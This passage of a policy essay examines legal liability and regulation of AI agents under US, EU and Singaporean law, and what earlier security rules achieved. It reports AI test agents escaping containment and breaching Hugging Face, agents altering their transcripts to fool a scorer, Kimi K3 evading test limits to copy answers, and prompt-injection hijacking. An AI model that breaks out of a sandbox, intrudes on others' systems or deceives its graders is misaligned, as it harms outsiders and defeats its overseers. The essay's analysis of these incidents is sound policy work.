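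An agent's own purpose can't substitute for a person's intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In early August a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users even though Amazon has forbidden it. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, a person does the "accessing" under the CFAA and the agent does not, which leaves open which person that is. Perplexity's users had told the agent to go to Amazon, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program causes an intrusion on its own.

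Some lawyers think current law could still apply. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company could claim ignorance. In his view, after several incidents every developer knows that its agents may break into other people's systems, so he would treat another break-in as at least "knowing". This is a good argument that companies have been careless, but it is less convincing under the CFAA, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing about a particular access.

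Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could be liable under the CFAA's recklessness provision, section 1030(a)(5)(B), if it deliberately disabled safeguards and left a model connected to outside networks. OpenAI did something close to that. But while the provision requires only recklessness about the damage, the access that led to it must be intentional.

The same distinction explains the case of Robert Morris, whose experimental program disabled part of the early internet in 1988. According to Techdirt, people cite his conviction as a precedent for charging OpenAI. The appeals court held that it was enough that Morris meant to release a program that entered other people's computers, even though he had not meant to do damage. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to attack only the targets in its test.

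The authorities have shown little interest in trying a novel legal theory. The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) director Kash Patel told Congress in September that investigators should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. That approach would exclude every laboratory incident disclosed so far.

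Victims can sue without proving a crime. A negligence claim would require them to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes two cases others have brought against OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. OpenAI is contesting the nonprofit's case and points to its published technical report, its slower development, and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

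### Liability for reckless developers and operators

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close the gap in the CFAA with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which MeriTalk outlines in *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer.

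This makes it less important whether someone wanted a particular break-in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing what its agents could do, since it was running the test to measure that, so a court would look at its safeguards. The restrictions on the agents' internet access would count in OpenAI's favour, but a jury might find it unreasonable that the company let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June.

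Much would depend on how courts interpret "reasonable". They might have to decide whether a hospital that runs a commercial agent can rely on the developer's safeguards or needs its own, and whether an open-weight model's safeguards are reasonable if users can easily remove them. This could take years, although published standards would help. NIST's tenets could become a measure of reasonable care even though they are voluntary.

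Hawley compares agents with other products and, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, predicts that companies will take more care with training if they have to pay for the damage. Murphy wants executives to face prison. Bailey, the former Justice Department official, doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to treat all technologies alike. This objection seems weaker than his point about the present law, because Congress could require reasonable care from anyone who runs software capable of breaking into other systems on its own, whether or not the software uses a language model.

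Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a related House proposal, deals only with lawsuits. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### Contracts that shift responsibility to customers

Senators are trying to make developers responsible, but some developers are using contracts to shift that responsibility to their customers. The law firm Dickinson Wright quotes the updated terms of a large AI provider it does not name, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

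General law already puts much of the burden on the customer. The firm explains that US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A business can't escape liability by blaming its software. In 2024, for example, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer its chatbot had given a passenger. Whether a business can then recover its loss from the developer depends on their contract.

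Suppose Maya's assistant sends her customer list to a stranger because the model followed a hidden instruction. The customers never agreed to the AI provider's terms, so those terms don't stop them from suing the provider. But they will probably sue Maya's company first, because they know it and it gave the assistant access to the list. If her company has accepted sole responsibility, it may have to cover the whole loss, even though only the developer could have trained the model to resist the attack.

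The customer should arguably bear some of the responsibility, because the customer decides what the agent may read and send, and the developer usually can't see how careful the customer has been. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) expects the customer and provider to share responsibility, because each may control and see things that the other can't. It advises them to negotiate which security standards apply, how the provider will demonstrate compliance, and how quickly it must report incidents. They should also consider whether "cybersecurity incident" includes prompt injection and misaligned behaviour, since otherwise the provider might have no duty to tell the customer about a hijacking.

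Large customers can negotiate these points, but a small firm that signs up online usually has to accept the standard terms and rely only on its own permission settings for protection.

### State laws and the dispute over replacing them

Congress has not agreed on a federal framework, so AI companies remain subject to state laws and to general statutes such as the CFAA, according to Roll Call. The state laws on advanced models deal mostly with very large disasters, and few of their provisions concern agent security.

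California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. This last risk describes the situation at OpenAI fairly well. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

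The law counts a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk only if the attack could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The known effects of the Hugging Face breach were far below these thresholds. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if the deception indicates a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts, though mainly to fool an automated scorer, and whether that qualifies is open to dispute.

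New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. This is shorter than the ordinary deadline under California's law, but neither law specifies how companies should limit an agent's permissions or manage its credentials.

State officials are already acting without specialized laws. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of its incidents. He argues that developers are legally required to ensure that their models do not commit or enable cyberattacks, both during testing and after release. ITWeb reports that he also joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models urgently.

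A federal law could preempt, or replace, the state laws. Supporters of preemption argue that developers can't reasonably follow different rules in every state, and that the cost would hold American companies back in competition with China. Opponents fear that Congress would remove the state protections without replacing them with equally strong ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

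The conflict between state laws on agent security is currently fairly small, since a developer could meet both reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. The content of a preempting federal law matters more, because a weak national rule that replaced state laws would leave victims with less protection than they have now.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft by a bipartisan group in the House, is one candidate for a national framework. Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish assessments of their models' risks. Independent organizations certified by the Commerce Department's AI testing center would audit the developers' compliance. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte later turned the draft's section on audits and transparency reports into a separate bill, according to the Washington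 Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### Voluntary promises, lawsuits or regulation

The Trump administration opposes new regulation mainly because it believes slowing American developers would help China. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Trump promised not to stifle the industry's growth and said the Justice Department would rein companies in if necessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers lawsuits. He told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety, and accused the AI laboratories of seeking an exemption.

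These statements assume that existing law is adequate for prosecutors and victims. The problems with the CFAA suggest that it is not, at least for criminal cases, and the FBI director's narrow view makes prosecution even less likely. Anyone who shares Bessent's confidence in liability therefore has a reason to support a bill like Hawley–Murphy. Former president Barack Obama objects more broadly that the United States does not rely on the threat of lawsuits to keep airlines, drugs and food safe.

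On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding". At a hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a company could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). An external auditor could find problems that a company has missed, but the accord does not legally require the company to act on the findings. It also offers nothing to an organization whose systems an agent has already entered.

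OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Binding rules would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. Large developers can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, which is one reason to examine their proposals closely. Hawley distrusts the industry's motives. He says the executives who call for regulation also want an antitrust exemption and a part in writing the rules, and he rejects both.

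Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want the government to do much more of the technical work. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes their letter of 13 October. They want the Commerce Department's testing center, now called CAISSI, to lead the development of measurable standards, including standards for the environments in which companies train and test agents. They also want government laboratories, universities and other outside evaluators to test models' ability to escape.

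The case for outside testing is strong. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that his organization investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation and that nondisclosure agreements limit what researchers can discuss. He added that companies now use AI systems to do much of the monitoring of other AI systems. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not depend on the company's goodwill.

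Cantwell and Rounds wrote again on 18 November, after attackers and researchers had used AI to find more weaknesses. They warned that defences were falling behind and asked for strong security standards for autonomous agents and faster deployment of defensive AI tools. In their view, individual companies cannot solve a problem that affects the whole digital economy. Neither letter creates a legal duty.

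The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants a narrower response. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue that established security practices, such as stronger sandboxes and monitoring, could have prevented the Hugging Face breach or reduced its effects. They advise legislators to focus on risks that real incidents have demonstrated, and to fill gaps in existing law so that AI companies can't take unreasonable risks with other people's security.

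The record of the breach mostly supports EFF's approach, since conventional security advice would have ruled out the agents' shared server and credentials. The case for monitoring is less convincing, because OpenAI let the test continue after its alarm went off. A law based on EFF's approach would therefore need to cover how a company responds to warnings as well as which safeguards it installs.

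## Rules in the European Union and Asia, and the call for an international standard

Most American proposals on agent security are not yet law, but the European Union (EU) already has two laws that apply to agents. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that connect to a network. The AI Act covers AI systems, and the duties it imposes depend mainly on what a system is for. Both laws take effect in stages, and most of their security duties for agents begin only in December 2027.

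### How EU law reaches agents

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the AI Act does not define an agent. But the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents. It covers a machine-based system with some autonomy that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. The duties that apply depend on what the agent is used for. In the paper's comparison, an agent that summarizes meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties, while one that screens CVs is "high-risk" and has to meet the Act's full requirements, even if both use the same technology.

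*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the phrase "Agentic AI" to the Act in July 2026. The phrase appears only under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the types of AI system that a certification body can assess. The code gives developers and deployers of agents no new duties.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behavior, keep logs, and allow human oversight. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with the strictest applying to those that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them against attacks, secure them, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model doesn't take on these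 duties unless it retrains the model heavily. The Commission's non-binding guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used for the original training.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) puts most of its duties on the manufacturer. The product must have secure default settings, keep out unauthorized users through measures such as authentication, and have as few entry points for attackers as possible. The manufacturer must also keep a list of the product's software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years.

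Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and provide details within 72 hours. It must also submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

| Duties | Who bears them | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Manufacturer | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | 11 September 2026 |
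| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and updates | Manufacturer | €15 million or 2.5% | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: models with systemic risk | Model developer | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| AI Act: high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Mainly the provider, with some duties for the deployer | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Mainly the provider, with some duties for the deployer | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2028 |

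The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two amounts. Under the AI Act, the lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies and, since the July amendments, to slightly larger "small mid-caps". The Cyber Resilience Act exempts small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Although both laws apply uniformly across EU countries, their penalties therefore depend partly on a firm's size.

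### One assistant under both laws

Suppose Maya's company is in Belgium and buys her assistant from a small software vendor, which built it on a large American developer's model. The vendor designed both parts of the assistant, a program on Maya's computer and a cloud service.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the vendor is the manufacturer. Its duties extend to the cloud service because the law's definition of a product, reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures*, includes "remote data processing solutions". The law would probably not apply if the vendor offered the same assistant only through a website, with nothing to install. This gap is significant because many agents are sold this way. A separate directive, NIS2, sets security duties for larger cloud providers and for organizations in sectors such as energy and health, but it might not cover a small vendor.

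The Cyber Resilience Act is hard to apply to prompt injection. It requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and an agent's tendency to follow planted instructions is arguably one. Read literally, the rule could keep every current agent that handles outside text off the market. Regulators are unlikely to go that far, because the requirement depends on the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks. A vendor would have a stronger defence if it could show that a hijacked agent has little access for an attacker to misuse.

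As long as Maya uses the assistant only for mail and meetings, it is not high-risk under the AI Act. It becomes high-risk if the personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. If the vendor sells the assistant for that purpose, the vendor has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. If the vendor sells it only for office correspondence, Maya's company has changed its purpose and becomes the legal "provider". The company could then have to produce technical documentation and set up a risk management system for software it did not write. The original vendor must help by providing information and access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

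Nannini and colleagues argue that the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement means an agent's permissions must be enforced outside the model. The experiments on hijacking support this as an engineering approach. The legal claim is less certain, because they infer it from the Act's general requirement of resilience, and the Act doesn't prescribe how to achieve that.

Which regulator is responsible depends on whether the same company made the model and the assistant. A national authority would supervise the vendor, because another company made the model. If the model's developer also sold the assistant, the AI Office would normally have sole charge, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. The July amendments let the AI Office inspect premises, demand access to a system and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to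 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

### Overlaps and gaps

The two laws overlap, and the July amendments are meant to spare companies from doing the same work twice. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates this provision to 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the requirement applies to recruitment agents. The arrangement is sensible if assessors check for attacks specific to AI, such as prompt injection. If they check only for ordinary software flaws, a company could pass without addressing an agent's main weakness.

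Overlapping reporting duties are harder to manage. If a planted instruction makes Maya's assistant send out the customer list, her company will probably have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under the General Data Protection Regulation. If the attacker used a flaw in the product, the vendor must also file a report, and NIS2 may require a third from Maya's company. Each report serves a different purpose, but the same few people may have to write them while still trying to stop the leak.

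An agent that a company builds for its own use falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because the company doesn't supply it to anyone. The AI Act covers such an agent if its use is high-risk. An in-house agent that reconciles invoices or restarts servers may have broad access to the company's systems without being subject to either law's security requirements. Data protection law still applies if the agent handles personal data, and NIS2 applies in some sectors.

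A customer can also undo the vendor's precautions. The vendor must ship the assistant with secure settings, but Maya's company may then give it access to the whole shared drive. The Cyber Resilience Act places no duty on the company as a user. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and arrange human oversight, but it does not require this for an ordinary mail assistant.

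A vendor that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules take effect can keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Agents change often, so many will lose this exemption, but vendors and regulators may disagree about which updates are significant. Nannini and colleagues describe a related problem with agents whose behaviour changes as they run. They conclude that high-risk agents can't currently comply if those changes can't be traced.

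The EU's rules are least suited to agents that break into computers without being told to. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to manage risks throughout development, but signing it is voluntary. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report a flaw that a "malicious actor" has exploited. If agents again escaped through a supplier's server software, as OpenAI's did in July, the supplier might reasonably doubt whether an agent with no attacker behind it counts as a malicious actor.

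### The unfinished standards

The laws state goals and leave most of the technical detail to harmonized standards. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, as SpringLex's *Article 27 Presumption of conformity* (2024) shows for the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act works the same way. Without standards, a company has to justify its own methods and can't be sure that a regulator will accept them.

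The EU gave late standards as one reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026. More than 1,000 experts are working on standards for the Act through the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. By early 2026, only the quality management standard had been through public consultation, according to Nannini and colleagues. The cybersecurity standard, which matters most for agents' permissions, was still a confidential draft, and the risk management draft had attracted over 400 requests for reconsideration. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable vote.

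The standards may still leave gaps for agents. The security researchers' most detailed catalogues of attacks on agents appeared too late to influence the cybersecurity draft. Another standards body, ETSI, is writing seventeen product-specific standards for the Cyber Resilience Act. Its standard for web browsers excludes those with built-in AI agents, which are the most exposed to prompt injection.

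International standards don't fill the gap. ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection, but it offers guidance rather than requirements that an auditor could test. ISO/IEC 42001 is certifiable, but it addresses risks to the organization that uses it, rather than the risks to other people that the AI Act covers. Neither gives a company the presumption of conformity with the Act that a harmonized standard would.

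### Singapore's voluntary framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Companies face no penalty for ignoring it, though they remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do.

The framework advises companies to first decide whether a job suits an agent, then limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it, which is close to what NIST proposed nine months later. It also recommends that companies define when a person must approve an action, such as before a payment or the permanent deletion of data.

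EU law is binding but less specific than Singapore's advice about agent identity and human approval. Neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act expressly requires a separate identity for each agent. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but whether a person must approve an action beforehand usually depends on the provider's assessment of the risk. Maya's company would therefore learn more from Singapore's advice about how to set up her assistant, but EU law gives the company more power to hold the vendor to account.

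### The open letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models capable of cyberattacks. The call had 499 signatures by 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

In the letter, the scientists first ask organizations that develop, deploy or test such models to adopt "high-assurance" containment immediately. At first, this means keeping the models disconnected from the internet by default. For models that remain connected, the organizations should weigh each action they permit against how hard it still is to predict the model's behaviour. The scientists also want common international standards for this kind of access and more research on making models predictable.

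They also propose a body, developed with governments and experts in AI and security, that would set containment standards and keep a register of failures. Arab48 says organizations would have to notify the body of containment failures, and that these failures would later become public. Governments would have to pass laws or sign an agreement before the body could require laboratories to report anything.

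Disconnecting the test machines would have prevented Anthropic's accidental breaches, because those machines were supposed to be offline. It would also have closed the route OpenAI's agents used, although OpenAI would first have had to supply the software they needed. InfoCom mentions another case, in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment and copied answers from the website GitHub. Disconnection is much less useful for a deployed assistant like Maya's, which can't answer mail offline. For such agents, the letter's advice on limiting permitted actions matters more, though a criminal running a downloaded model would ignore both measures.

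Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The signatories also blame "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Poor engineering is a good reason to want a containment standard, regardless of one's view of existential risk.

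Political agreement will be harder. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. But the Act exempts testing before release, so it is doubtful that it is sufficient for the incidents that prompted the letter. The US government prefers voluntary commitments, which the signatories consider inadequate. Canada's AI minister and his G7 counterparts have discussed a council that would assess models instead, but that is also only a proposal.

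A shared register may be easier to achieve than shared rules. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia who signed the letter, compares it to how airlines learn from one another's accidents, and says countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations. Banks offer a precedent. Since 2002 they have pooled anonymized records of losses from fraud and system failures through an association called ORX, whose database now holds more than a million events.

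The ORX example comes from an Observer opinion article by an adviser to companies who doubts that countries will soon agree on anything substantive. The author proposes that large buyers write common security requirements into their contracts with AI vendors, including independent tests and access to evidence after an incident. Insurers could add pressure, as they did when they required multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) for cyber insurance. Contract requirements could take effect sooner than a treaty and, like conditions in federal purchasing, might also benefit smaller customers. But the author concedes that companies also have reasons to accept weak standards and underreport their own incidents. Contracts also do little to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not a party to any agreement about the test that led to its breach.

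## What earlier uniform security rules achieved: payment cards, breach notices and Cyber Essentials

Large buyers, insurers and governments have set common security requirements before. The payment card industry has a detailed standard for businesses that handle card data. US states require organizations to tell people when their personal data has leaked, and the UK certifies organizations that adopt five basic precautions. All these rules have been in force for over a decade, long enough for their effects to show, though none was designed for AI agents.

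Those effects are still hard to measure. A firm that follows a security rule may also be better managed than one that doesn't, and might have had fewer break-ins anyway. The breach-notification laws offer the best chance of separating the effect of a rule from the effect of good management, because states adopted them at different times.

### Payment cards: a long list that firms stop following

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has 12 main requirements, covering areas such as authentication, protection of stored card data and regular security testing. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard enforce the standard through the contracts that let businesses accept cards. A business that breaks the rules risks fines and, eventually, losing the right to take cards. Large merchants generally need a formal assessment, while many small ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire.

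Verizon, which sells assessments, publishes a regular study of how many companies meet the whole standard.

| Year of data | Assessed companies in full compliance |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% |
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |

eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) gives the 2013 figure, and Security Management's *Payment Problems* gives those for 2016 and 2019. The figures for 2012 and 2014 follow from the failure rates that Digital Transactions reports for interim assessments, which companies carry out between their annual ones. In 2014, 80% of companies failed the interim assessment. A company can therefore pass its annual assessment and fall below the standard within months. Verizon describes a pass as proof of compliance only at that moment, and only for the sites and systems the assessor examined.

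Between 2013 and 2014, compliance improved for 11 of the 12 requirements but fell from 40% to 33% for the other, regular testing of security systems, according to Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment*. Testing is a particularly bad requirement to neglect because it is how a company would discover that its other protections had lapsed. When full compliance fell again after 2016, Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) blamed a lack of long-term planning and difficulty keeping qualified security managers.

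Thieves have also broken into certified companies. Target's chief executive said the retailer was certified in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its stores.

Verizon responds that none of the breached companies it had studied was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because most companies fail interim checks. If compliance made no difference to theft and 80% of companies failed, ten breached companies would all be out of compliance about 11% of the time. At the 2012 failure rate of 92.5%, the figure would be 46%. Investigators also look harder after a break-in, and the standard has so many detailed requirements that they are likely to find one the company was not meeting.

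Verizon's compliance figures are not enough to estimate how much theft the standard prevents. That would require comparing similar businesses that came under the standard at different times or faced different levels of checking. The figures do show that most companies did not keep up the full list of requirements all year, even under a contract with serious penalties.

### Breach notices: a duty to tell people

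California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and every other state had one by 2018. These laws generally let organizations decide how to protect data but require them to notify the people affected if it is lost or stolen. State attorneys general enforce the laws, and some states also let victims sue. Penalties vary widely. In the early laws, the maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida.

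Breach notice laws could reduce harm in two ways. People who receive a notice can close accounts or freeze their credit before a thief uses their details. Companies may also invest in security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices, and only this second effect would reduce intrusions.

The basic duty is the same across the country, but the details vary by state. Some states require a notice whenever an outsider has probably acquired the data, and others only if harm is likely. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) compares the state laws using 50 questions. A company must follow the law of each state where affected customers live, so a shop in Oregon must notify its California customers under California law.

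#### Using the different starting dates

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states that had a disclosure law with states that did not yet have one. This comparison was possible at any point from 2005 to 2009 because the laws took effect at different times: eight in 2005, 19 in 2006 and 17 over the next three years. Five states still had no law at the end of 2009.

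Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, illustrates the difference-in-differences method with two states. Between 2006 and 2007, reports of identity theft in Colorado, which had adopted a law, fell by 3.5 per 100,000 people, from 92.5 to 89. In New Mexico, which had no law, they rose by 4.5, from 83 to 87.5. If reports in Colorado would otherwise have risen by the same amount as in New Mexico, its law prevented 8 reports per 100,000 people. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between the two states and of any national trend that affects both. The estimate is wrong if something else that affects reports changed in only one state.

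Romanosky and colleagues applied the same idea to all 50 states over 16 half-year periods, which gave them 800 observations. In simplified form, their model was

ln *T*ₛₜ = *β* *L*ₛₜ + *θ*ₛ + *λ*ₜ + controls + *ε*ₛₜ,

where *T*ₛₜ is the number of identity thefts reported in state *s* during period *t*, and *L*ₛₜ is 1 if the state had a law and 0 if it did not. The term *θ*ₛ allows for lasting differences between states, *λ*ₜ for national changes over time, and *ε*ₛₜ for chance variation. The controls included income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. The coefficient *β* is the estimated effect of the law.

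The researchers measured identity theft rather than breaches because a law that forces companies to disclose breaches raises the known number even if the real number stays the same. Identity theft is a less direct measure, but it seems to respond to breaches. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) examined 19 events in which at least 10 million records leaked and found that identity theft increased afterwards. A placebo test using times without such a breach found no significant increase.

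Romanosky and colleagues estimated in a working version of their study that breach notice laws reduced identity theft by 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.8%. They put the reduction at 6.1% in the published article. They also checked whether states with more identity theft had adopted the laws sooner, which could have distorted the comparison, and found no sign of it.

The result is credible but not very robust. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* describes an earlier version of the research, with data only up to 2007, that found a reduction of just 2%. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. The effect was statistically significant a year after a law began, but not after six or eighteen months. The researchers suggest that people may have paid attention to the notices at first and later ignored them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than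 10% of the 163,000 people affected accepted the company's offer of free credit monitoring.

The size of the effect is also a little puzzling. The abstract applies the 6.1% to identity theft caused by breaches, but the data cover identity theft of every kind. The abstract attributes at most 35% of known cases to breaches at companies. If the laws affected only those cases, they would have had to prevent about 17% of them to reduce all identity theft by 6.1%, which is a lot given that many people ignored the letters.

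#### Did companies become more secure?

Later researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws reduced breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019. They found no reduction in the number of breaches or records exposed. Identity theft fell in the years up to 2010 but did not change significantly over the whole period.

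Because the laws themselves make breaches visible, Vaaler and Greenwood repeated their analysis without the breaches they knew about from state attorneys general, and the result was the same. This reduces the problem but may not remove it, since a notice can also reach the press or a victims' group. A comparison between states can also miss some of the laws' benefits. A national company has to comply as soon as a few large states have laws, and if it then improves security everywhere, customers in states without a law benefit too.

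*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reaches the opposite conclusion from data on individual firms. It reports significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect, especially at firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. Firms under the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with information technology backgrounds. The evidence that the laws reduced identity theft for a time is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prevented intrusions.

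Customers may not have given companies much reason to improve their security. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied the US retailer Home Depot, where thieves stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. The study compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with 114 stores farther away. Customers could switch most easily at the stores near a Lowe's, but in the weeks after the news broke, neither sales nor visits fell there relative to the other stores.

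The estimate for visits is fairly precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The estimate for sales is much less precise and is compatible with a fall of up to about 16%. The result also comes from only one retailer, so it can't settle the question, but it gives little support to the idea that fear of losing customers makes companies more careful.

#### Which duties went with less identity theft

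Kesari estimated the effect of individual provisions. For each state that adopted one, he combined other states into a "synthetic" state with a similar trend in identity theft before adoption, then measured how far the two trends diverged afterwards.

| Provision | Average change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| A state's first notification law | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
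| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A fixed deadline for notices | −9.3% |
| A right for victims to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice when thieves take encrypted data along with the key | −11.5% |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

These figures can't be added together, because states may have adopted several provisions at once. Some states also had increases that the averages don't show. But the figures suggest that it matters who receives the notice. A regulator or credit agency has more expertise and resources than most consumers, and can act on a notice that they would throw away.

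The increase in the last row is surprising, since a law without exceptions should leave companies fewer excuses. People who constantly receive warnings about harmless breaches may learn to ignore the serious ones, much as users of agents do with constant approval requests. The additional notices may also have led more people to report identity theft, even though it didn't become more common. Kesari considers this second explanation possible but sees little evidence for it.

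### Cyber Essentials: five basic controls

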